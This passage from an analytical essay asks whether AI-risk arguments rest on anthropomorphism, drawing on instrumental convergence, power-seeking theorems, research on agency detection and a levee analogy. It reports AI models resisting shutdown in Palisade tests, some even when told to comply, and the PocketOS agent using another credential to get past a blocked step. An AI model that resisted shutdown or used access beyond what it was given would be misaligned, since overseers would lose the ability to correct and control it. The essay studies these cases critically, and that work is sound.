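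Byrnes admits that he only skimmed the essay, but his question exposes a gap, because Rao offers almost no support for his low estimate. Rao answered that extra computing power does not make a machine much better at coping with the real world. That may be true, but it is a claim about how much power intelligence brings, and it would apply equally to a machine with rich experiences.

Part of Rao's argument still holds. We have to assume that a machine is a subject capable of resentment to predict that it will resent its treatment, but not to predict that it will find a way around a locked door.

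### Whether intelligence needs a wish to survive

Mueller's second objection in *Artificial General Intelligence* is that people project goals and self-preservation onto machines. Some writers on AI give machines a survival drive from the start. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, defines general intelligence as the ability of an autonomous agent to exploit its environment, and explains that the agent does this on its own behalf. This definition includes agency, as does the one in OpenAI's charter. He also argues that any generally intelligent agent needs internal drives like those of animals to succeed in a complex and dangerous world. The most basic is self-preservation, which gives rise to others such as risk avoidance and the pursuit of dominance.

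Minai's evidence is that animals, including humans, are the only examples of general intelligence we have. But every animal descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so we would expect all of them to have a survival drive whether or not intelligence required one. One of Minai's examples is a robot waiter that must avoid falling downstairs with the soup. To do that, the robot only has to predict that a fall would spoil the delivery, and it doesn't need to fear death.

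Minai is more persuasive about autonomy. A robot waiter that asked for instructions at every table would be useless, so customers will want one that chooses its own means, and a machine that can choose its own means can choose harmful ones. However, the agency here comes from what people want to buy. A system that only answered questions could know just as much and have very little agency.

Mueller is therefore right to object when someone treats a wish to survive as part of intelligence. But the best-known argument for AI risk instead tries to derive self-preservation from goals that have nothing to do with survival.

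### How almost any goal could make survival useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Nick Bostrom developed it in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), where he divides it into two theses.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In a chess program, for example, a search procedure finds sequences of moves, and a separate scoring rule determines which positions count as good. If a programmer reversed the scoring rule, the program would use the same search to try to lose.

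Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a warning against anthropomorphism. He argues that being good at planning does not make a goal seem trivial. People may expect a brilliant machine to find paperclips too trivial to care about because they tend to associate great intelligence with wisdom.

Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis because they think that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved by it. A more practical problem is that the thesis only concerns what is possible. Developers don't choose goals at random, and language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human values along with their abilities. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give tumours to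 every living person to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad's exchange is evidence against the old idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people mean. It is weaker evidence about how a system will act, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it has a task to finish. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to know exactly what its operators meant, but fear that it won't care.

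Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. More computing power would help it play better. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess.

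These steps rely on agency. The robot has to select actions for their expected effect on its chess and recognise that being switched off would affect its chess. It doesn't need fear, pride or a sense of self. Omohundro uses "drives", a word that suggests an animal, to mean tendencies that will appear unless designers counteract them.

The argument for large-scale danger could still assume human-likeness in how long goals last. Human desires often last for years, so a reader who hears that a machine has a goal may imagine a lasting one without noticing. But a robot that only wanted to finish one game by six o'clock would have little reason to care about next year's electricity supply. The argument needs a lasting goal, and its defenders have to show separately that machines will have one.

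### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to test whether such conclusions came from treating AI as human. They use Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical worlds. At each step, the agent takes an action that leads from one state to another, and chance sometimes affects which state comes next. A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

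They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R is a reward function. The average runs over many possible ones.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count.
- V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under R, starting from s.
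- R(s) is the reward for already being in s. The formula subtracts it because the agent had no control over where it started.
- (1 − γ) / γ puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A dead end, such as being switched off, has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three choices it would be 3/4. More options give an agent more POWER, and the calculation doesn't involve any human trait.

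The main theorems are about optimal policies. Suppose a machine can end up permanently in one of three states, switched off, running in a workshop or running in a warehouse, and is scored only on its long-run average reward. Being off is the best outcome in two of the six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states, so in the other four the optimal policy avoids shutdown. If the machine had 99 alternatives to being off, shutdown would be best in only one assignment out of every hundred. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result for worlds in which one set of outcomes contains a copy of another. They apply it to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

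The proof shows that an incentive to avoid shutdown can arise without any instinct for survival, so Mueller's charge of projection doesn't apply to it. But the theorems assume an idealised form of agency, since an optimal policy never makes a mistake and only maximises reward. They also assume a world with a finite number of states that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks aren't like this and that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal, though they expect their key conclusions to generalise.

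"Most" also has a technical meaning here. It counts every way of shuffling rewards among states equally, as if a designer were just as likely to reward a ruined kitchen as a clean one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real designers try to choose good rewards. A machine rewarded only for being switched off would switch itself off at once. The formula also defines power as having options, which is different from having power over people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking options would lead an agent to take power over people.

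Later work removes some of these limits. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extend the results beyond perfect optimisers to a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), still thinks that the theorems as a group assume too much about agents' goals and the situations they face, in particular that an agent, or the process that trained it, maximises a sum of rewards over time. He nevertheless thinks there is an important truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, and he defends it in a different framework, without claiming that this makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous.

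### Paperclips and diminishing returns

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and that ends up turning the Earth into paperclips and the means of making them. Mueller replies that diminishing returns would stop it. Whether he is right depends on what the machine values and what it counts as a drawback.

The simplest objective is linear, so every clip is worth the same. With a concave objective, such as the square root of the number of clips, each extra clip is worth less than the one before. A machine could also have a bounded goal, such as "make at least 100 clips", which is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

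| Objective | Value of going from 100 to 101 clips | Value of going from 10,000 to 10,001 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clips | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of the number | 0.0499 | 0.0050 |
| At least 100 clips | 0 | 0 |

Mueller has most reason for optimism in the second row, but diminishing returns alone don't stop this machine, because even the millionth clip is still worth something. The machine stops only when making the next clip would lose it more value than the clip adds. If it loses 0.005 on the same scale for each clip, it stops at about 10,000 clips. If it finds a way to cut that loss to a tenth, it goes on to about a million. A more capable machine would presumably be better at reducing the loss, so it would stop later.

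Mueller might instead mean that production itself gets harder, as wire runs short and each new clip takes more effort. A factory owner would eventually stop because the owner has to pay for the wire, but the machine would stop only if its objective counted the effort as a loss. If its objective counts only clips, it will put any amount of effort into making one more.

Concave objectives, which have diminishing returns, make gambling less attractive. Suppose a machine can either have 10,000 clips for certain or take an even chance of getting 30,000 or none. A machine that values clips linearly gambles, because the average of 15,000 clips is better than 10,000. A machine that values clips by the square root of their number declines, because the certain option is worth 100 and the gamble is worth about 87 on average. Trying to seize a country's steel supply is a gamble of this kind, so diminishing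 returns could prevent it even if they would not stop ordinary production.

A machine with the bounded goal gains nothing from a hundred-and-first clip, but it can still gain from more resources if it is unsure whether it has made 100 good ones. The zeros in the table assume that it is certain. Suppose it puts the probability at 0.99, because it might have miscounted or some clips might be faulty. The expected value of its position is then 0.99. If counting again with a better camera would raise the probability to 0.999, the camera is worth 0.009 to the machine. Another check that raised the probability to 0.9999 would be worth 0.0009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so a machine that loses nothing by acquiring resources always has a reason to acquire more.

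A penalty removes this incentive if it is larger than the gain. If the penalty is 0.001 per check, the machine makes the first check and skips the second, and if it is 0.01, the machine makes neither. But the penalty has to cover everything the machine might use. If the objective only penalises the use of electricity on the company's bill, the machine can use stolen electricity without penalty.

Designers could also tell the machine to consider only plans with at least a 0.99 chance of success and to choose the one that uses the fewest resources. Without the second condition, the machine might choose an enormously wasteful plan that also meets the threshold. Or they could limit the machine from outside by giving it a fixed supply of wire and no access to other systems. The incentive would remain, but the machine would lack the means to act on it.

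The incentive can also be too weak to lead to drastic action. If trying to seize a power station had a 5 per cent chance of provoking people into destroying the machine before it finished, the attempt would reduce its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.95 at best. A bounded machine would do better to count again. It would try something drastic only if it was almost certain not to be stopped, so the danger depends on how capable the machine is.

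Mueller's claim therefore doesn't hold in general, but he is right to consider what pursuing a goal would sacrifice. A paperclip maximiser is dangerous because its objective leaves out nearly everything that would make a person stop making paperclips.

### Neither a person nor a lawnmower

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "mechanomorphism" for the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. The paperclip story can lead people to assume this and imagine a stupid machine that keeps making clips because it doesn't know any better. They think this is as much of a mistake as imagining an angry machine.

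Yudkowsky and Soares reject two arguments about AI risk, although both support their own conclusion. The first, that AIs will take revenge for their unpaid work, anthropomorphises them. The second, that AIs will carry on blindly until they destroy humanity, never realising that people would object, treats them as simple machines. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the film *The Matrix* combines these errors, since its machines are too cold to have emotions and yet feel disgust at human ones. In 1989 Kasparov called the idea of a computer chess champion ridiculous because a machine would always remain a machine. He wrongly assumed that finding moves like his required a human-like mind.

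Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI can act as though it wants something, by overcoming obstacles and persisting, without feeling any desire. If so, proving that an AI has no ambition doesn't prove that it is as harmless as a thermostat. From this, they predict that advanced AI is likely to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect. A mind unlike both humans and simple machines might do that, or might do something quite different, so the prediction needs its own evidence about how training shapes goals.

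Deep Blue also illustrates how limited agency can be. It overcame the obstacles Kasparov put in its way, but it could not have tried to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because its calculations covered only the chessboard. Instrumental convergence applies only to a system that can represent its own shutdown as affecting its goal.

### Competence without lasting goals

Even a system with a broad picture of the world may not have the sort of goals the argument needs. Thorstad points out that Bostrom, in defining instrumental convergence, infers from the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals that many agents would probably pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents with several goals often decline to pursue one at the expense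 of the rest.

The argument for catastrophe also requires machines to seek so much power that they would permanently disempower everyone else. Agents can seek some power without going this far. Most people, for example, want to be paid, but very few seek permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks the usual appeal to misalignment doesn't show that machines would seek that much power. A machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would have reason to fear it.

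Thorstad is right that the inference needs support. His example shows that an agent can want money without stealing it. Defenders can answer that he doesn't rob banks because he has values that people normally have, and that a machine might lack those values or hold them too weakly. The example is reassuring only if AI resembles humans in this respect, and sceptics who assume that it does may be anthropomorphising too.

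A deeper objection is that a competent system may not have a stable set of goals. Many arguments for power-seeking assume that an AI is well described as optimising goals, often by maximising expected value as the paperclip machines did, but Thorstad notes that this assumption may be false. A language model might plan skilfully for an hour to repair a program, then help its next user with the opposite aim, and carry nothing over between the tasks. It would show agency within each task, but its behaviour as a whole might not serve any single outcome.

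Defenders sometimes reply that incoherent agents make themselves worse off. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. A capable system should therefore resolve such conflicts. This gives it a reason to be consistent where inconsistency would leave it worse off, particularly within a single project, but not a reason to adopt one goal for everything it does, because an assistant that serves two customers with opposed aims loses nothing by the conflict.

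AI systems may come to pursue long-term goals more because their work demands it than because of any general principle about rationality. To run a business for a year, a system needs something that keeps its decisions directed at the same result throughout, whether a lasting internal goal or a written plan that it rereads every morning. Companies that want machines to do such work will have to build in that persistence. The resulting goals would last as long as the assignments, and a year is long enough for extra money, computing power and continued operation to be useful. The demands of the work wouldn't explain a goal that outlasted the assignment or that the machine put ahead of its instructions.

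## How people attribute intent to natural hazards, and whether AI is a similar case

People have often been wrong about which things have goals. Many societies have explained storms, droughts and epidemics as the work of gods, spirits or witches. If the same habit leads people to see intent in AI, a system's seeming to want something is weak evidence that it does. Psychologists have studied this habit since at least the 1940s, and their work supports some parts of the comparison between natural hazards and AI better than others.

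### Moving shapes and unreliable gadgets

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. They asked 34 women to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The others described living things, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has planned to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

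Heider and Simmel told the 36 students in a second group to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and half thought the film showed two men fighting over a woman. Another 44 students watched the film in reverse. All but two still described human actions, but their stories had much less in common. In one student's story, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill, and in another's it was a father quarrelling with his wife about their child.

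Heider and Simmel planned the movements in their film, shifting cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures. They themselves wrote that the triangles "fight", because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. A student who saw a chase had therefore understood the film quite well. The experiment shows how readily people describe movement in terms of goals, but it wasn't designed to measure how often they are wrong to do so.

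People attribute intent to things more readily in some situations than in others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three causes: people reason from what they know best, themselves and other humans, particularly when a thing looks or moves like a person; they want to understand and predict the things around them; and they want company. A storm mostly engages the wish to understand, whereas a chatbot can engage all three, because it writes like a person, often behaves unexpectedly and will talk to a lonely user at any hour. If the theory is right, people should see a mind in a chatbot even more readily than in a storm.

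Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested whether the wish to understand things leads people to see minds in them. They asked 49 students how often their computers went wrong and how far the computers seemed to have minds of their own. Students who reported more problems tended to see more of a mind in their computers, with a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But students who knew little about computers may have had more trouble with them and also been readier to credit them with minds.

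To rule out such explanations, Waytz and colleagues described 30 gadgets to 32 people. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal and either runs away or jumps on its owner when the owner presses snooze. Some participants read that the owner could program which it would do, and others read only that it would do one or the other. Participants credited gadgets with more of a mind when the description made them seem unpredictable, but the effect was small. The average rating rose from 1.69 to 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7.

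In the last study of the series, thinking of a thing in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. A story about what an AI wants could have the same effect on an analyst without improving their predictions of what the AI will do.

### Whether people see too many agents

*Religion and Morality* summarises an evolutionary explanation from the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett. For our ancestors, mistaking a predator for a tree rustling in the wind was far more dangerous than the reverse mistake, so natural selection should have favoured people who erred towards seeing agents. Barrett calls the supposed mechanism a hyperactive agency detection device. In broader versions of the theory, the mechanism also leads people to attribute events with no clear physical cause to an agent.

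Suppose that being caught by a predator is 1,000 times as bad as running away. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand. If the chance is one in a hundred, running is the right choice, even though 99 out of every 100 runs will be unnecessary. This reasoning justifies running, but not believing that a predator is likely to be there. Similarly, precautions against AI could be worth taking even if most alarms turned out to be false. The case for them would then depend on the size of the possible loss and on some estimate of its probability, and feeling alarmed doesn't provide that estimate.

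Researchers have questioned whether the mechanism exists. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes studies in which people with stronger supernatural beliefs were more inclined to report a human figure that was not on the screen. It also cites work linking such beliefs to a tendency to attribute intentions to thunderstorms and earthquakes. However, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, judge that there is only weak evidence linking false detections to supernatural belief. In one experiment they cite, exposing people to supernatural ideas beforehand did not make them more inclined to report a walking figure.

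Szymanek and colleagues tested Andersen's rival theory that people see agents that are not there when they already expect agents and the evidence is unclear. They showed 74 people short animations of moving dots. In half the animations, 12 of the dots traced a walking person, and in the other half those dots were scrambled. Extra dots made the walker harder to see. The researchers told one group that 75 per cent of the animations contained a walker, and the other group that 25 per cent did. People who expected more walkers reported more, and the gap between the groups was largest when there were the most extra dots.

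The extra dots also made people more cautious overall, so they became more likely to answer that there was no walker. This does not fit well with the theory that poor evidence automatically pushes people towards seeing agents. One weakness of the study is that expectations had no detectable effect on the 26 participants who guessed its purpose before the halfway point. Perhaps people can correct for an expectation once they notice it, but the researchers had not planned to compare these participants with the others.

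*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points to decades of science fiction about machines with near-human or superhuman minds as a source of people's expectations of AI. Someone who has watched many such films and then reads an ambiguous log has both the expectations and the ambiguous evidence that Andersen describes. The paper also proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. The PocketOS agent's apparent confession invites this mistake, whereas storms produce no text to misread.

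Szymanek and colleagues suggest that expectations can also cause people to miss movement that is really there. An engineer who is sure that an AI agent is only a tool could overlook signs that it is working around a safeguard.

### Storms, disease and murder

Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, in "Blaming God for Our Pain" (2010), connect belief in a divine mind with human suffering. In *Supernatural Explanations Across the Globe Are More Common for Natural Than Social Phenomena*, Jackson, Wilbanks and colleagues summarise earlier research suggesting that people more readily give a supernatural explanation of a flood when it has a natural cause than when a human caused it. On this account, people look for an unseen agent when they can't find a visible one. AI is different because it has makers, so people can blame a company. But in the invented bank-hacking stories described earlier, when the AI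 chose its own means, readers rated it as a bigger cause than its user.

Jackson and colleagues studied whether societies use supernatural explanations more for natural events or social ones. Their research assistants used anthropologists' descriptions of societies around the world to check how people there explained six kinds of harm. The assistants recorded a supernatural explanation as absent only if the anthropologists had documented the harm itself. A supernatural explanation could involve a god, an ancestor's spirit or a human with magical powers, such as a witch. The Cayapa of Ecuador, for example, attributed lightning to the sword of a Thunder spirit.

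The study published in 2023 covers 114 societies, and an earlier version covers 109. Scimex's *We're more likely to invoke the supernatural to explain natural events* reports the published study's figures.

| Harm | Societies with supernatural explanations, published study | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 96% | 92% |
| Food scarcity | 92% | 78% |
| Natural hazards | 90% | 84% |
| Murder | 82% | 45% |
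| Warfare | 67% | 49% |
| Theft | 26% | 18% |

Supernatural explanations of natural hazards are very common in both the earlier and published versions of the study by Jackson and colleagues, who found no sign that this was because hazards happened more often. It is less certain that such explanations are more common for natural hazards than for social events. The gap between natural hazards and murder was 39 percentage points in the earlier version, which counted only explanations that a society widely accepted, but only 8 points in the published study.

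The distinction between natural and social events is also unclear. One passage the researchers give as an example of a supernatural explanation of murder describes fatal illnesses and sudden deaths that the Papago people of North America blamed on witches. Many of those deaths were presumably natural. The information also comes from outsiders, and Jackson and colleagues warn that Western assumptions may have influenced what these anthropologists wrote.

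These figures also don't measure how such beliefs affect preparation for disasters, because Jackson and colleagues recorded how people explained hazards but not what they did about them. They cite evidence that disasters can strengthen religious conviction, but that is the effect of disasters on belief, not of belief on preparation. They also made no assumption about whether people held natural explanations at the same time. A farmer can believe that a spirit sends the drought and still store grain. Using the history of storm gods to argue that seeing intent leads to bad safety planning would also require evidence about shelters, food stores and warnings.

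### The comparison as an argument

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* explicitly applies the idea of over-detected agency to language models, and Freire and colleagues also use it to explain why people see minds in AI. Their subject is how people respond to systems they can talk to. To turn the comparison into a criticism of the case for AI risk, a critic has to add a premise about how people imagine future machines. The full argument would run roughly like this:

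1. People tend to infer intent from events that are large, harmful and poorly understood, whether or not anyone intended them.
2. People imagine advanced AI as an event of this kind.
3. So the fact that people see intent in advanced AI is weak evidence that it will have any.

The conclusion follows fairly well from the premises, but is easily mistaken for a stronger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would see intent in a powerful and puzzling technology 95 per cent of the time if it had goals, and 90 per cent of the time if it had none. Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and then learns that people do see intent in the technology, should raise the probability of real goals from 50 per cent to about 51. The observation therefore gives very little support to people who believe the technology has goals, and none to the sceptics.

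Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Disease is a good example because it has the highest figure in both versions of Jackson and colleagues' study. Evil spirits don't cause infections, but many infections come from bacteria, which are alive, spread from person to person and evolve resistance to drugs. Someone who had correctly rejected the spirits could still have wrongly assumed that disease was as unresponsive as the weather. People had to study disease itself to learn whether it would adapt.

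The argument also doesn't apply to people whose belief doesn't come from an impression of intent. Instrumental convergence, for example, is the argument that a system with a goal such as playing chess has a reason to avoid being switched off. A person could accept this without ever feeling that a machine was alive, and a critic would have to find a fault in its premises. The psychology does undermine a claim like "it obviously wanted to escape" when the only evidence is that the behaviour gave somebody that impression.

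AI also differs from natural hazards in that companies train AI agents to complete tasks, so we should expect some goal-directed behaviour if the engineers succeed. Nobody designs storms or earthquakes, so we never had a similar reason to suspect that they have goals.

### Whether assuming a goal improves prediction

If impressions of intent are unreliable, analysts need another way to decide when to talk about goals. As Freire and colleagues explain, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs, desires and goals, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. Analysts can use it as a test by asking whether assuming a goal gives better predictions than a simpler description does.

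A flood fails this test. If we assume that the water wants to reach the sea, we can predict that it will flow through the lowest gap in a wall and, if workers fill that gap, rise until it reaches the next lowest. But we can predict the same things from gravity, and gravity also lets an engineer calculate how fast the water will come. The assumed goal even leads to wrong predictions, because water can't plan. If water had this goal, we would expect it to climb out of a hollow to reach a deep valley just beyond the rim, or to wait until the guards had left before flooding through a wall.

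Assuming that a thermostat has a goal usually predicts its behaviour correctly, but adds almost nothing to knowing its switching rule. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" and "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" give the same predictions on an ordinary day. But if someone holds a candle under the sensor on a cold night, the heating goes off even as the room gets colder, which only the switching rule predicts.

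Assuming that a chess program has a goal makes its moves much easier to predict. No human opponent could work out Deep Blue's next move from the state of its circuits, but anyone who assumed it was trying to win could predict that it would take an undefended queen or block a threat of checkmate. These predictions work even in positions nobody has seen before. A beginner could also predict that Deep Blue would win without being able to predict any of its difficult moves. But the goal is useful only for predicting what happens on the board.

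Assuming a goal would also have been useful with the PocketOS agent. An analyst who thought of it as a script would have expected it to stop at the credential problem, while one who thought it was trying to finish a task would have expected it to look for another way, and might have checked beforehand which other keys it could reach. This is only weak evidence, since it comes from one incident, and the analyst still wouldn't have known exactly which goal to assume.

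The same test can separate agency from human-like agency. Someone who claims that the agent panicked should say what panic predicts, perhaps that the agent makes more mistakes when its user writes that disaster is close. Researchers could vary the wording and count the mistakes. If the number didn't change, the claim of panic would not have helped predict the agent's behaviour. If it rose, they would have learned that urgent wording makes the agent less reliable, but they could say so without mentioning panic.

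People have to make these predictions in advance. Afterwards, an analyst might explain the deletion by a wish to finish the task, but might equally have explained a refusal to delete anything by a wish to please the user. An account that fits whatever happens predicts nothing. Waytz and colleagues found that describing things in human terms makes them seem more predictable, so analysts can't rely on their own sense that a story about goals has helped. They need to compare how accurately it predicts behaviour with how accurately a simpler account does.

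The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that as a conversation goes on, people soon stop feeling that ELIZA, an early chatbot, is a real speaker, but keep that feeling with modern language models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long exchanges, and that even when a model stays consistent, better performance may only strengthen the illusion of a real speaker. Taking the intentional stance toward a model doesn't settle whether it has a mind, but people planning safeguards can usually leave that question open.

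### Three levees

Whether a hazard changes its plan in response to defences affects how people should defend against it. Suppose three levees protect a town, with failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 if struck. A storm that strikes one at random breaches it with probability 0.043, the average of the three, while an opponent who picks the weakest succeeds with probability 0.10. Engineers then repair the weakest levee so that its failure probability is also 0.01. The storm's chance of a breach falls to 0.013, but the opponent switches to the levee that is now weakest and succeeds with probability 0.02.

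| What strikes the levees | Chance of a breach before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Storm that hits one at random | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| Storm that always hits the originally weakest levee | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Opponent who picks the weakest | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Opponent who tries all three in turn | 0.127 | 0.040 |

Repairing the weakest levee helps in every case, but it helps less against an opponent who picks the weakest levee than against a storm that always hits the same place, because the opponent switches to another levee. Before the repair, the town couldn't tell these two hazards apart, even with a long record of hits on the weakest levee, since geography might have put that levee in the path of the storms. The town would have to watch what happened after the repair.

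The opponent in the last row only has to keep trying after a failed attempt, which a fairly simple program could do. It doesn't need to know which levee is weakest. The figures for this opponent assume that the levees fail independently.

The town's best use of money also depends on what it faces. Suppose it can afford either to cut the weakest levee's failure probability from 0.10 to 0.08 or to make the other two levees unbreakable. Making the other two unbreakable is slightly better against the random storm, with a breach probability of 0.033 instead of 0.037. But it doesn't help against the opponent who picks the weakest levee, because the breach probability stays at 0.10 instead of falling to 0.08. In this example, mistaking the opponent for a storm raises the breach probability six times as much as mistaking the storm for an opponent. If the three levees had been almost equally weak,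 the second mistake could have been the worse one, so the example doesn't show that assuming an opponent is always safer.

Real floods are more complicated than the storms in the table. When engineers raise one levee, the water may spill over a neighbouring one instead, which looks a little like the opponent's move. But engineers can use a map of heights to predict where the water will go, whereas a human attacker might dig a tunnel, bribe the person who controls the sluice or wait for a public holiday. The PocketOS agent's key was also a route that nobody had planned for. These opponents only have to look for another way in when the first one fails, whether or not they hate the town.

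### Disaster without intent

Some writers compare AI to a natural disaster for the opposite purpose, to argue that it would be dangerous even if it wanted nothing. *AI as a natural disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around January 2024, argues that talk about agency leads people to wonder why an AI would want to kill them. On this account, they think of films, find no particular reason for an AI to hate them, and stop worrying. The post therefore aims to establish that capability is dangerous before anyone mentions motives.

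The author asks readers to imagine a text that explains perfectly how to kill every human being. If someone found a printed copy, the sensible response would be to destroy it without debating how kind the average reader is. If one person in a hundred would follow the instructions, letting a single person read it would carry a 1 per cent risk of extinction. With a hundred readers who decide independently, the risk would be about 63 per cent. The author argues that an AI able to find this text among all possible texts is as dangerous as the printed copy, so anyone who calls such an AI safe has to prove it.

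Much of this assumes, as the author admits in a footnote, that such a text exists, that the AI can find it almost instantly, and that nobody can stop the search. The text also has to defeat whatever safeguards people have in place, and the author accepts that more safeguards would require a more intelligent AI. If a system could do all this, it would be reasonable to demand that its makers prove it is safe. The thought experiment gives no evidence that any system has this ability or soon will.

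The text also differs from a natural disaster because it does nothing until somebody acts on it. People can restrict access to a dangerous book or program, but not to an earthquake. The post's other imaginary book, a plan for taking over the world in 2,335 steps, is even less like a storm. It contains a fallback for every step that fails, so it includes the kind of replanning that makes the opponent at the levees harder to stop. The post makes a good case that harm doesn't require malice, but it doesn't show that harm on this scale could happen without anything like agency, because the ability it describes includes planning around obstacles, and someone or something still has to carry out the plan.

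One commenter doubts that the analogy is needed, saying that most people outside the forum quickly see why it is a bad idea to build something that is much smarter than humans and has uncertain motives. The commenter adds that many films have had this plot. Those films may make the idea easier to explain, but they also make people's quick agreement weaker evidence that the idea is right.

In *Domination*, Butterick compares AI to a tornado. He expects the catastrophes AI causes to be "consequential but not agentic", because it will feel nothing about the people it harms, just as a tornado feels nothing about houses. He concludes, fairly, that we shouldn't be reassured when optimists say these systems have no desire to take over.

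But Butterick also expects a dominating AI, unlike a tornado, to depend on people, show no symptoms for a long time and discover that giving people benefits reduces their resistance. His comparison to a tornado describes what the AI would feel, but he expects it to act like an opponent who responds to what people do. A town can build tornado shelters without worrying that the next tornado will adapt to them, but it couldn't assume the same about the AI he describes.

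## What the behaviour of AI agents shows about goals

The town in the levee example could identify its opponent only by watching what happened after a repair. Researchers can study AI agents in much the same way, by putting an obstacle in front of them and recording what they do next.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers had also told the models to allow the shutdown. Three models still avoided being shut down, in 12, 7 and 1 of 100 runs.

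There are at least three ways to describe what these models did. They may have been pursuing the goal of finishing the problems, to which shutdown was an obstacle. They may have responded mechanically to conflicting instructions, since a program that can't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown has to fail at one. Or they may have imitated human text, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

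These descriptions lead to different predictions. A model pursuing a goal should try another route when one fails, and drop a route that no longer helps. If conflicting instructions cause the behaviour, it should disappear once someone makes clear which instruction comes first. If the model is imitating stories, its behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles a familiar plot, even when the action achieves nothing. More than one description can be true at once. For example, a model could take a goal from a badly worded instruction and report its progress in phrases it learned from people.

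Mueller reads such tests as cases of conflicting instructions and sees no will of the machine's own in them. Palisade's researchers don't claim that the models wanted to survive either. They attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the models were working towards an end or merely failing to reconcile two commands.

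### Changing the instructions

The best way to settle this is to change the instructions and see what happens. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later Palisade study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which put thirteen models through a similar test. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when they had a task to finish and only a warning that the next request would shut them down.

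The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its current task, the figure fell to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when they wrote that the instruction took priority over all others.

Such large effects from a change of wording partly support Mueller. But conflicting instructions can't explain the highest rates, which occurred when the models hadn't been told to allow the shutdown. Their only instruction was to solve the problems, and they kept following it. A system can also be both mechanical and goal-directed, as the chess computer Deep Blue showed.

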